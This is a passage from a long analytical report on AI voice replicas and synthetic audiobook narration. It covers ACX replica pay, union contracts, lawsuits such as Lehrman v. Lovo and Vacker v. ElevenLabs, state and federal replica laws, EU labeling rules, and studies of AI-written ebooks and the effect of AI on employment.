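5. The author reviews each chapter and approves the whole audiobook. ACX checks the title information and puts the audiobook on sale, naming the narrator's "voice replica" in the narrator field.

Narrators therefore have a veto over each book, and Audible promises not to use a replica commercially without the narrator's consent. They have less control over the recordings they submit, which ACX may use to develop its voice technology even if they turn down every offer.

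The program also gives narrators less protection against cancellations. In a live production, the author approves the first 15 minutes before the narrator finishes the book. Under ACX's 2021 terms, an author who cancels a ten-hour royalty-share book between that approval and the final one owes the narrator $1,100. Replica productions have no 15-minute check, and the author can cancel up to seven days after receiving the audiobook. A narrator could correct ten hours of audio and then earn nothing, which is presumably why ACX urges narrators to message the author early and often.

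### What a replica earns on one novel

At first ACX offered narrators only a royalty share for books read by their replicas. Since July 2025 they have also been able to charge a fee per finished hour, or combine a smaller fee with a royalty share, according to ACX's *Now in Beta* (2025). Under the current royalty terms, a narrator whose replica reads the book gets 12.5 percent, half the usual 25 percent, and the author gets 37.5 percent instead of 25.

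The table applies these terms to the ten-hour novel from earlier. It assumes 400 sales at $10 each for either version. The narrator and author negotiate the fee for a replica, so the table also assumes a rate of $50 per finished hour. Finally, it assumes that checking and correcting the replica's reading takes 15 hours.

| | Narrator reads the book | Replica reads the book |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $4,000 | $500 (assumed) |
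| Royalty share, 400 assumed sales | $1,000 | $500 |
| Hours of work | 60 | 15 (assumed) |
| Flat fee per hour worked | $67 | $33 |
| Royalty share per hour worked | $17 | $33 |

On a royalty share, the replica earns the narrator half as much per book but twice as much per hour. If both versions sell equally well, the replica pays better per hour whenever correcting it takes less than half as long as a live reading. But the replica pays less per hour than a flat fee. A narrator would need eight replica books at $500 each, taking 120 hours in total, to match a single $4,000 fee for 60 hours of work.

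Sales matter just as much as the percentage. If 40 people bought the novel, the replica's royalty share would come to $50, or about $3 an hour. The assumed $500 fee would pay more for any book that sold fewer than 400 copies, as many would.

When members listen, Audible takes each member's monthly payment after deductions and divides it among the titles that person used, in proportion to their regular prices, under the terms in ACX's *Audible's New Royalty Model*. If $15 is left after deductions and the member listens to this $10 novel and a $20 one, $5 goes to the $10 novel. Its narrator gets 63 cents if a replica read it, or $1.25 if the narrator did.

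Advertising pays far better for the use of a replica. The novel would have to sell more than 1,300 copies at $10 to earn its narrator the $1,670.15 that a performer gets, on top of a session fee, for one year's online use of a single ad.

### Famous voices

A celebrity's replica is worth more because buyers want that particular person. Michael Caine, who agreed to a replica of his voice for a 2026 audio edition of the *Odyssey*, could negotiate for himself, and his name would help sell the edition. A narrator few listeners know by name has much less to bargain with.

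Caine's consent also protects only Caine. If the producers would otherwise have hired a narrator for the *Odyssey*, that narrator lost a booking to a replica, even though Caine agreed to its use and was presumably well paid. The same could happen on a smaller scale within ACX, where a popular narrator with a replica can take on more books at once, including some that might otherwise have gone to less established colleagues.

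### Publishers that use stock voices

Crabtree-Ireland considers fully synthetic performances the greatest danger to jobs, because they need no particular performer, even as a model. The union's 2026 contract with film and television studios makes such performances harder to use. A studio that wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and show that it brings "significant additional value" (quoted in Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers*, 2026). The studio must show this value in comparison with both a human performer and a replica of one. The two sides then have about 26 days to bargain. If the studio goes ahead without an agreement, it risks arbitration with potentially unlimited damages.

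Members approved the contract by 91 percent to 9, although fewer than one in five voted, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The union did not ask for a ban. Crabtree-Ireland argued that AI companies outside the union's contracts would ignore one, and that studios feared losing business to those companies. He had made a similar point about AI in 2023, when he told actors that "you just can't block the technology from happening," according to LAist.

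This is the best answer the union has found to stock voices, but it would be much harder to apply to audiobooks. The few large film studios need union actors for most of what they make. A self-published author who uses Virtual Voice has probably never hired a union narrator and does not have to notify anyone. A publisher that uses Apple's synthetic voices picks only a type of voice, and Apple selects the particular one, according to Apple's *Digital narration*.

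The union has also sought payment for people whose recordings go into a general voice model. Its 2024 agreement with Ethovox, a company owned and run by voice actors, covers a model in which no single performer's voice should be recognizable. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Deal on AI Protections With Digital Replica Company Ethovox* reports that performers receive session fees and a share of revenue for as long as the model exists. Those who supply old recordings get at least one session fee, and Ethovox needs written consent from the performer or the performer's estate (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). The agreement pays contributors fairly but does nothing for a narrator who loses work to the model without having recorded for it, whereas the AFM's funds at least paid for work that other musicians could do.

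The German publisher Argon shows how a company can respect performers' consent and still publish audiobooks without hiring a narrator. On November 10, 2026, it launched a series of €0.99 audiobooks of classics that AI had condensed to 30 minutes, beginning with works by Heinrich Mann, Marie von Ebner-Eschenbach and Arthur Schnitzler. Argon uses only licensed voices from ElevenLabs, has its editors check the texts, and labels every audiobook as an AI production, according to the trade magazine article *argon startet KI-Experiment longstoryshort um Klassiker der Backlist zu bewerben* (2026).

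Argon's managing director, Frederik Wehmeier, called the series an experiment meant to interest listeners in the company's full-length human readings. If it succeeds, he might extend it to editions in simple language. The publisher Heike Schmidtke said AI would never match the depth of a human interpretation. The series may bring Argon's narrators more work, but only if people who buy a half-hour summary go on to buy the whole book.

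The low price alone does not explain why Argon used software. At ACX's American rates, half an hour of narration, editing and mastering would cost about $200. If Argon kept half of the €0.99 price, about 400 sales would cover that. Many summaries might not sell that well, but an established publisher could have afforded to try human narrators. Software is also cheap enough for readers to make similar audiobooks themselves. *Klassiker in 30 Minuten* (Tischer, 2026), published six days after the launch, explains how to do so at home with a prompt and ElevenLabs.

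Narrators who object to such a series can refuse to record for the publisher. That would hurt Argon, which depends on human readings for the full-length editions that the series advertises. German dubbing actors have used the same tactic in a dispute with Netflix over AI, and Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schafft KI Synchronsprecher ab?* reported that the German voices of *Stranger Things* joined the boycott. Viewers know those voices from earlier seasons, so they would notice replacements. Narrators have no such leverage over an independent author whose first audiobook uses a stock voice, because that author never needed them.

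## Consent rules for cloned voices

In 2023 someone used Stephen Fry's recordings of the Harry Potter novels to clone his voice illegally, according to Millicent Weber, in *From cloning romance authors to YouTube piracy, AI is transforming audiobooks*. Union contracts could not have prevented this, because they bind only the companies that sign them. Against a stranger, a narrator has to rely on the law. How much it helps depends on what the stranger did:

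- trained a general voice model on the narrator's recordings, so that it learned how people speak without necessarily sounding like the narrator
- generated a replica that listeners would recognize as the narrator
- sold a soundalike, which could come from a human impressionist or from software that had never processed the narrator's recordings
- imitated a narrator who had died and could neither agree nor refuse

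### What copyright leaves out

Copyright in a sound recording covers the sounds on that recording, not the voice that made them. A company infringes the copyright if it sells copies of an audiobook without permission, but not if it makes a new recording that imitates the narrator's voice, because the US Copyright Act expressly allows such imitation, however close. A replica of the voice reading a different novel also repeats nothing from the original recording.

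Training raises a separate question, since a developer normally has to copy recordings to train on them. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) describes the law on training with other people's material as still evolving. Even if developers do need a license, it may not come from the narrator, because the author often owns the recording.

Famous performers have some protection against human imitators. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement in which another singer had deliberately imitated her. But the court limited its ruling to widely known voices imitated to sell a product. The ruling may not help most audiobook narrators, because few people could recognize their voices and an audiobook is not an advertisement.

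### Lehrman v. Lovo

Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, have tested how far American law protects a voice. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), they took jobs in 2019 and 2020 through the freelance site Fiverr from people who turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells AI voice-overs. They thought these were limited recording projects for research, as the law firm Offit Kurman explains, but later found their own voices in YouTube videos and podcasts. They sued Lovo in New York, hoping to represent other actors as well.

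On July 10, 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken allowed the actors to proceed with all their contract claims, their claims under New York's privacy and deceptive-practices laws, and one copyright claim, according to *US Court Rules AI Voice Clones Don't Infringe Copyright* (2025), a notice from Pollock Cohen, the actors' lawyers. He dismissed the federal trademark claims and the claim that the clones infringed copyright by mimicking the actors' voices.

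Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) explains that the judge only allowed the actors to amend and refile their claims about training, which matches the account of the actors' lawyers. The BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward* reported that those claims would proceed too, which seems to be wrong.

The contract claims survived because the actors' messages with Lovo's staff on Fiverr and the site's terms of service supported the allegation that Lovo had used the recordings for more than the actors had agreed to, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (2025). Someone who clones a voice from a published audiobook has usually made no promises to the narrator. The privacy claim would be more useful in that case, because New York requires written consent to use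 a living person's voice in advertising or trade, even if the two sides have no contract.

The actors may never collect much. In May 2026 Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. The judge paused the actors' suit shortly before a hearing on another motion to dismiss it. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). If 100 actors shared the difference, each would get about $2,300 before legal costs.

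### The voices called "Bella" and "Adam"

In August 2024 two audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, sued ElevenLabs in Delaware. According to Law360's *Vacker et al v. ElevenLabs, Inc* (2024), they alleged that the company had cloned their voices without consent or payment and was letting customers use the clones for free under the names "Bella" and "Adam." An author choosing "Bella" from a menu would presumably have taken it for a stock voice, but if the allegation was true, it was a replica of a narrator's voice, offered without the narrator's name.

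The narrators claimed that ElevenLabs had misappropriated their voices. They also sued under two copyright rules that don't depend on owning a voice, one against bypassing copy protection and one against removing copyright information. The authors Brian Larson and Vaughn Heppner and the publisher Iron Tower Press joined the suit, perhaps because they owned rights in some of the recordings.

The two sides settled after mediation in August 2025, which left other narrators without a ruling they could use. It was the first settlement among the 48 copyright lawsuits against AI companies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025). Under the *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025), filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, the plaintiffs gave up the right to bring the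 same claims again, and each side agreed to pay its own legal costs. The filing gives no other terms, so it is unclear whether ElevenLabs paid the narrators anything.

### Tennessee, California and New York

Several states have passed laws about voice replicas. The table compares them with the federal NO FAKES bill, which Congress has not passed.

| Law | Who has protection | Valid consent | Remedy | Main exemptions |
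|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Everyone, and heirs for at least 10 years after a death | Prior consent, in no particular form | Injunction; actual losses plus the user's profits; possible misdemeanor charge | News, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting use, as far as the First Amendment protects them |
| California's AB 2602 and New York's similar law | Anyone who contracts to perform services | A reasonably specific description of the uses, or help from a lawyer or union | The replica clause is unenforceable | Uses consistent with the original contract and performance |
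| California's AB 1836 | Dead people whose voices had commercial value, for 70 years | Agreement from whoever holds the rights, often the heirs | $10,000 or actual losses, whichever is more | News, commentary, satire, parody, most biography and fleeting use |
| NO FAKES bill | Everyone, and heirs for 10 to 70 years after a death | A signed, reasonably specific license, for at most 10 years if the person is alive | Injunction; at least $5,000 per work from an individual or $25,000 from most companies | News, commentary, satire, parody, most biography and fleeting use |

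Tennessee adopted its publicity law to protect Elvis Presley's estate. That law did not protect anyone's voice, according to *Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Fowler, 2025). The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), in force since July 1, 2024, extended protection to voices, including simulated ones. Performers don't have to be famous, but the sound must be "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual." Liability extends beyond advertising to anyone who knowingly releases an unauthorized replica, which should include a publisher that uses one for an audiobook.

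Software companies are liable in Tennessee only if the main purpose of their product is to produce a particular person's voice and they know the person did not authorize it. A program that can clone anyone's voice from a sample seems to fall outside this rule, even if some customers use it illegally.

Suing may also cost more than it brings in. Suppose a small publisher releases a ten-hour novel in a narrator's cloned voice. The narrator has lost a fee of perhaps $2,000, and the publisher may have made no profit to recover. The full statute, reproduced in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), allows only members of the armed forces to recover attorney fees and triple damages. For most narrators, an order to stop selling the book would probably be worth more than the money.

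Tennessee requires consent but does not set out what a valid agreement looks like, so a company could argue that a broad clause in an old contract was enough. California addressed this problem with AB 2602, now section 927 of its Labor Code. According to the Daily Journal's *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence*, a replica clause is unenforceable if three conditions are all true:

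1. It allows a replica to replace work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of how the company may use the replica.
3. Neither a lawyer nor a union with suitable contract terms represented the performer.

A narrator with no lawyer or union might sign a contract for one novel that includes a clause letting the producer use the narrator's voice "in any medium." If the producer then has a replica read the sequel, the narrator could argue that the clause does not permit this. The producer might reply that it had always planned to hire someone else for the sequel, so the replica did not replace any work the narrator would have done. If a lawyer had represented the narrator, the vague clause would probably stand.

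California's AB 2602, codified as Labor Code section 927, applies to new performances from January 1, 2025. It affects only a contract's replica clause and does not itself award damages. New York's General Obligations Law has a nearly identical rule for performances from the same date. Neither law seems to cover a clause that only lets a company train a general model, as Findaway's clause did for Apple.

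### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the United States a right to control replicas of their voice and appearance. The 2026 version is the fourth in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Donaldson's *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, although some senators were concerned about its effect on legitimate speech. Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

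The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would require a living adult to sign a replica license personally, while the version introduced in May also allowed a representative to sign. After the license ended, the company could keep selling the audiobooks it had already made but could not make new ones. The limits on licenses would not apply where a union contract already addresses replicas.

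The minimum damages would make lawsuits over obscure books more worthwhile. A publisher that knowingly released ten novels in a narrator's cloned voice would owe at least $250,000 plus the narrator's attorney fees, no matter how few copies it sold. A website that hosts users' uploads could owe up to $750,000 per work if it made no good-faith effort to follow the bill's rules on removing replicas. Labeling the voice as AI would not be a defense.

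Like Tennessee's law, the bill targets software designed or marketed to imitate specific people without permission. Companies that sell general cloning tools would not be liable merely because a customer misused them. A business that is not an online service would be liable only if it knew a replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. An author who chose "Bella" in good faith would therefore not be liable, even if the narrator later proved the voice was hers.

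The bill would also exempt a company from liability for a purely coincidental resemblance to a real person's voice if that person was not publicly known or the voice had no commercial value. A narrator who makes a living from her voice but is unknown to the public could therefore lose a claim against a company that matched it by chance. Proving that the match was not a coincidence might require the company's training records.

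The bill would do little for performers who have already signed away their voices, because it would apply only to licenses signed after it became law. It would leave in place state replica rules that existed on January 2, 2025, and Donaldson gives the ELVIS Act as an example. California's two laws took effect a day earlier, so they should remain in place too.

### Voice rights and personal data in Europe

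A German court has protected a performer against an AI soundalike without a special law on replicas. The case involved Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis into German. According to the law firm CMS, the court held in August 2025 that an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice in online videos infringed his personality rights just as a human impersonation would. The court noted that the resemblance was deliberate and found that a significant part of the audience believed Lehmann had taken part. This reasoning applies however the software was trained, but it would help a narrator less if the audience did not know their voice.

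In Britain, performers whose voices have been cloned have to piece together claims from copyright, data protection, trademark law and "passing off," the rule against falsely suggesting that someone is connected with a product. CMS's *When AI steals your voice, UK law is silent* (2026) describes growing concern that these laws fail to protect them.

European data protection law may fill only part of the gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and a company needs consent or another legal basis to process it. Stricter rules for biometric data apply only when a company processes the data to identify someone uniquely. A company that clones a voice could argue that these rules don't apply because it wants to imitate the speaker, not identify them. The regulation does not protect the dead, though individual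 countries may.

### Labels for synthetic narrators

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required businesses to disclose when audio they publish is a "deep fake," meaning AI content that resembles real people or events and could pass as authentic. A publisher that released a convincing replica of a narrator's voice would normally have to disclose it, though it could do so less prominently for an obviously creative work. A stock voice that doesn't resemble a real person may not count as a deep fake. In advertising, the agency usually has to label deep fakes, according to an Austrian industry guide that Rijo cites.

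In December 2024, two audiobook trade groups, the Audio Publishers Association and the British Audio Publishers Group, issued guidelines that cover both generic synthetic voices and those based on real actors. Publishers describe their books to retailers in a standard data format called ONIX, which has separate codes for synthetic male, female and neutral voices and another for a synthetic voice based on a real actor. The groups ask retailers to show this information where listeners look for the narrator's name, as in "Narrated by: Amir (AI Voice)."

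The guidelines suggest labeling a partly synthetic production once software has generated more than 10 percent of a voice. In a ten-hour novel with one narrator, a publisher could therefore replace up to an hour without telling listeners. An hour is ample for correcting mistakes, and it could also cover a short chapter that the narrator would once have returned to record.

Labels help listeners find a human reader if they want one, but they don't require anyone to ask for a performer's permission. The guidelines are also voluntary, so a pirate who uploads a cloned reading to YouTube has no reason to follow them.

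### Who can agree for Barbara Cartland?

In 2026 the Australian company Bolinda Audio announced a replica of the British romance novelist Barbara Cartland's voice under an exclusive agreement with her estate, according to The Bookseller's *Bolinda creates AI cloned voice of Barbara Cartland for new audiobooks*. Cartland died in 2000, long before anyone could have asked her about it. Her granddaughter Tara Parker, who manages the estate, welcomed the partnership. Bolinda would not give The Bookseller details of how it had developed the voice.

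The replica greets listeners at the beginning of each audiobook and speaks again at the end, while human actors read the novels. Cartland wrote 723 books, and only a handful were available as audiobooks before the agreement, so the project could create a good deal of work for narrators. Millicent Weber reports that fans still called the plan "creepy" and "gross" on social media.

The estates of Judy Garland and Laurence Olivier licensed the actors' voices to ElevenLabs, whose app lets users choose a celebrity voice to read a whole book, according to AOL's *Laurence Olivier, Judy Garland and James Dean to narrate audiobooks*. Garland's daughter, Liza Minnelli, spoke for the estate. Michael Caine, by contrast, advised on the *Odyssey* that uses his synthetic voice and was paid for it, according to The Daily Beast's *Oscar Winner’s AI-Generated Voice Used for ‘The Odyssey’*.

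Laws on cloning a dead person's voice protect the heirs' control of it more than the dead person's wishes. The law firm Perkins Coie describes California's AB 1836 as expanding the existing ban on unauthorized replicas of dead personalities. The law covers sound recordings, which should include audiobooks. But an estate can generally agree to a replica without showing that the dead person would have wanted one.

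How long heirs keep control of a voice can depend on old recordings. In Tennessee, their exclusive right can end after the first ten years if they do not use it for two years, but keeping a recording of the person on sale counts as use. A narrator's heirs might therefore keep the right for decades because one audiobook was still on sale. The NO FAKES bill has a similar rule, with a limit of 70 years. Someone who died as long ago as Cartland would qualify only if the estate registered within 90 days of the law taking effect and showed that it had recently authorized public use of the voice. Bolinda's introductions might count as such use.

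If Cartland's estate controls the copyright in her novels, Bolinda would have needed its permission to record them in any voice. A company that wanted to use Cartland's voice to read someone else's book would not need that permission, and British law gives her heirs no clear right to refuse.

### What consent is worth to a narrator

A consent rule can stop a publisher from replacing a narrator with a copy of the narrator's own voice, but the narrator can still lose the booking to a lawful stock voice or another performer's licensed replica. Stricter rules may make stock voices more attractive, since a publisher can use one without negotiating with anybody.

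The right to consent to voice cloning is worth most to performers whom listeners already know. In Publishers Weekly's *The Audiobook Business Learns to Embrace AI*, Storytel's chief executive, Helena Gustafsson, said that the audience for synthetic voices was still very small and that listeners who could choose a human narrator did so, but that many listeners used the licensed replicas of popular narrators.

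Supporters of consent rules can reply that software has to learn from somebody's recordings. If developers needed permission to train on them, even narrators whose voices nobody would recognize could charge for it. Ethovox already pays its contributors a share of revenue.

This reply is a good argument for a right that narrators mostly don't have yet. The NO FAKES bill would cover replicas and the tools built to make them, not the training of a general model. Even with such a right, many narrators would compete to sell much the same thing. Developers could also use free recordings, such as those that LibriVox volunteers have released into the public domain.

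A one-time payment might make up for only a small amount of lost work. Suppose a developer licensed 1,000 hours of narration at $500 an hour, well above the usual rate of $200. Narrators would receive $500,000, the same as they would earn from reading 250 ten-hour novels at the usual rate. If the software then replaced them on more than 250 such novels, narrators as a group would lose more in fees than they had gained, though they would also work fewer hours. Virtual Voice produced more than 100 times as many titles as those 250 in its first six months.

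## What the two cases share and what carries over to other work

Once an orchestra's contract had run out, nothing stopped a cinema owner from relying on recorded scores, and little now stops a publisher from using a stock voice. In most other ways, narrators have so far been in a better position than the musicians were.

| | Cinema musicians | Audiobook narrators |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About half of union theater jobs gone in two years | Synthetic narration at 0.03 percent of American revenue five years after Google's first trial |
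| Unmet demand | Very little, since most cinemas already had music | Very large, since at most about 5 percent of books have an audiobook |
| Form of employment | Weekly wages, often under a contract for a season or more | A fee or royalty for each book |
| Union coverage | Strong in big cities, weak in small towns | Many publishers, but few self-published authors |
| Control of the technology | Film companies that also ran the big theater chains | Technology companies that also sell the audiobooks |
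| What performers can withhold | Live playing, which owners no longer needed | New readings and consent to replicas, but not stock voices |

Cinema musicians were replaced faster than audiobook narrators, even though sound equipment was expensive and Amazon's Virtual Voice is free. A large theater could soon recover the cost of the equipment by dismissing its orchestra. An author who switches to software saves one narrator's fee on one book, and many of the authors who use it could never have paid that fee.

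Narration could therefore change faster than cinema music did if the remaining obstacles, such as ACX's ban on most synthetic narration, disappeared. The musicians' contracts protected them until a fixed date, and their union had a say in what came next. Narrators did not negotiate ACX's ban, and Amazon could drop it without asking them.

Who controls the technology also affects whom a union can bargain with. The theater chains employed the musicians and decided whether to install sound, so the AFM could bargain with the decision-makers. Amazon owns the narration software, the largest American audiobook store and the marketplace where many narrators find work, but a narrator's client is usually an author or a publisher. A good contract with that client does not change what Amazon offers other authors.

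### What a strike can still stop

A strike cannot stop a voice model that a company has already trained. During the 1942 recording ban, record companies lived on stockpiles, which lost value as listeners wanted new songs, and the companies needed musicians to play those. A trained voice model does not lose value in this way, because it can read novels written after developers built it.

The claim is wrong about the business, at least for now. Nearly all audiobook revenue in 2025 came from recordings by human narrators. If every narrator stopped recording, publishers would lose most of the new audiobooks that people buy. They could hold out for a while by selling older titles, as the record companies did with their stockpiles in 1948.

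A greater danger for narrators is that publishers would try synthetic voices on new titles during the strike. In the Vienna experiment, listeners rated human and synthetic voices almost identically, though the excerpts lasted only one minute. If sales didn't fall, some publishers might never return to human narrators.

A narrators' strike would also be harder to enforce. The AFM could keep musicians who broke the ban out of most paid engagements, but SAG-AFTRA has no such power over non-union narrators who find work through ACX.

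Narrators can still refuse to make new recordings for developers. Refusing matters most in languages that software reads badly, or when a company wants a replica of somebody listeners know. If a contract suspends consent to replicas during a strike, as in video games, performers can even stop a company from using a model it has already trained, but they can't do this with a stock English voice.

### How more audiobooks could make up for fewer human readers

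Software can read a growing share of audiobooks without reducing the number that people read. The arithmetic is simple:

human-narrated titles = all titles × share with audio × share of those read by people

Suppose authors and publishers release one million books a year. Spotify's figures imply about one audiobook for every 40 ebooks, so 2.5 percent is a realistic starting point for the share of books that have an audiobook edition.

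| Scenario | Share with audio | Share of those read by people | Human-narrated titles | Synthetic titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.5% | 100% | 25,000 | 0 |
| Audio grows fourfold | 10% | 25% | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Audio only doubles | 5% | 25% | 12,500 | 37,500 |
| Audio grows fourfold, but software takes more | 10% | 10% | 10,000 | 90,000 |

If the number of new audiobooks quadruples and the share read by humans falls from all of them to a quarter, narrators record as many books as before. If the number only doubles, the same fall in share halves their work. Software reads three-quarters of new audiobooks in both cases, so that figure alone doesn't show how much work narrators lose.

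The arithmetic does not show who keeps the work. Software might read 75,000 books that would otherwise have had no audiobook, leaving every narrator's bookings unchanged. Or it might take 10,000 books from narrators while other authors, encouraged by the growing market, hired people to read 10,000 more. Some narrators would then lose bookings and others would gain them, though the total would be the same. The formula also counts titles, not pay. If fees fell by half, narrators would earn half as much from 25,000 books.

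Cinema musicians had no comparable offset. The number of jobs depended on the number of cinemas, the share with music, the share of those with live players, and the number of players in each. Most cinemas already had some kind of music, so the share with music could hardly rise. Washington's straight picture houses cut about 90 percent of their musicians. At the new staffing levels, the city would have needed roughly ten times as many of these cinemas to keep the same number of jobs. Attendance did grow, but a cinema does not need more musicians to play for a larger audience.

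Books have far more room to grow, but people's listening time is limited. Suppose an author expects to sell 900 copies of an audiobook and earn $5 on each, enough to cover a narrator's $4,000 fee, which takes 800 sales. If listeners move a fifth of their time to synthetic audiobooks and this author's sales fall in proportion, expected sales drop to 720 copies and no longer cover the fee. The narrator loses the booking even though no software has read that book. On a royalty share, the narrator would keep the booking but earn a fifth less from it.

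This effect must be tiny at present, because synthetic narration accounts for well under 1 percent of listening on Audible. Machine-written text has spread much further, so the ebook market gives a better idea of what happens when cheap titles compete for the same customers.

### Machine-written books and human authors

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language ebooks on Amazon. Releases stayed at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel also ran detection software on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books. It found almost no AI text in books from 2020 to 2022, but by 2025 it flagged more than 60 percent of new releases.

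Most of the AI books attracted few readers. They averaged 5.9 customer ratings, compared with 81.9 for the human-written ones. Part of this gap reflects the kinds of books and how long they had been on sale. After adjusting for both, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books received 61 percent fewer ratings. The number of human-written books and the ratings they attracted stayed roughly the same.

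To find out whether established authors were publishing less, the researchers collected all 479,650 ebooks released since 2008 in eight narrow categories, including romantasy, economics and sports biography. They grouped authors by the date of their first book and allowed for how output usually changes over a career. Authors who had started before 2023 released about as many books as expected until the middle of that year, and more than expected from 2024.

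Reimers and Waldfogel concluded from this evidence that AI had not displaced these authors. That is true of their output, but an author can publish more and earn less. The count also includes books that established authors wrote with AI, about a tenth of their releases. And because it combines everyone who started at the same time, a few very prolific authors could keep the total up even if a larger number were publishing less or had given up.

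In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched 14,419 ebooks, nearly all self-published genre fiction, to daily Amazon sales from a large publisher's private data. They ran AI-detection software on the full text of each book. Books with more than 25 percent AI text made up 20 percent of the sample but earned only 11.3 percent of the revenue. Their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026.

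Their most striking figures are also the least reliable, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. By early 2026 the catalog was 38 times as large as in the first quarter of 2023, and 19 times as many books were selling, but revenue had grown only ninefold. Because the catalog started from nothing, it would have grown 13-fold over those 13 quarters even with a constant number of releases. Older books also still sell an occasional copy, which adds to the number of selling books without adding much revenue.

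Comparing books by their pre-orders and first 90 days on sale avoids this problem. Among books with no AI text that sold at least one copy, average revenue was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. Poorly selling AI books cannot have pulled these averages down, because the comparison excludes them. In the remaining genre, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, revenue per human-written book rose 35 percent. AI text arrived later in that genre than in the others and was least common there.

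Chakrabarty and colleagues call these comparisons associational, and other explanations are possible. The 2025 books had different authors, who may have been less experienced, and fantasy may simply have been popular. Average revenue rose in 2024 before it fell, which fits the theory poorly because AI books were already spreading. Still, human-written books had a smaller lead over AI books in genres with more titles in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. This is what one would expect if books were competing for a limited amount of reading.

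| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | Ebooks of all kinds, with eight narrow categories for authors' careers | Mostly self-published genre fiction, excluding books with almost no sales |
| Release dates | 2020–25, and 2008–25 for careers | January 2023 to March 2026 |
| Text checked for AI | A 1,000-word preview | The whole book |
| Main outcome for human authors | Number of releases | Revenue per book around launch |
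| Whose outcome | Authors who started before 2023 | Anyone whose book had no AI text, including newcomers |

The two findings are compatible, since an established author who released 10 percent more books and earned 20 percent less on each would lose 12 percent of their income. The studies are harder to reconcile on how popular human-written books remained, because ratings per book held steady in one while revenue per book fell in the other. The difference may come from genre fiction, which is only part of the larger sample. Ratings are also an imperfect guide to revenue, because cheap books attract ratings too.

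These studies suggest that the number of human-read titles could stay high while narrators earned less from each one. The many new machine-written books also raise the number of titles in the formula, but hardly any of them will sell well enough to pay for a narrator, so counting them would overstate the unmet demand for narration.

Narration may also be easier to replace than authorship. Readers look for particular authors, but an author or publisher buying narration may accept any suitable voice. Narration resembles stock photography in this respect. Reimers and Waldfogel contrast their result with research on images, including a study of a large stock-image marketplace where AI sharply reduced the output of other images.

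### Young workers, Canadian employers and call centers

In most occupations, employers can reduce staff by not replacing people who leave. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found signs of this in the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

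The gap came mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and it appeared in employment rather than base pay. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI may be slowing American hiring without raising unemployment. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, but contract terminations also fell, and total employment did not differ significantly at firms that used AI intensively.

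Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the American gap. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Remote work could also explain it, since many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study of 243 million hires by Lambert and Schindler, who found that the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappeared once they separated it from the effect of remote work. However, the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remained after they adjusted for remote work.

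Canadian data suggest a smaller role for AI than the American results do. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that hiring slowed in both exposed and unexposed jobs, and that almost 90 percent of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment. A later Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring. Some of the difference from the American results may come from the age groups studied. Signal49's employment figures for young Canadians cover ages 15 to 29, a range wide enough to hide weaker employment among new graduates.

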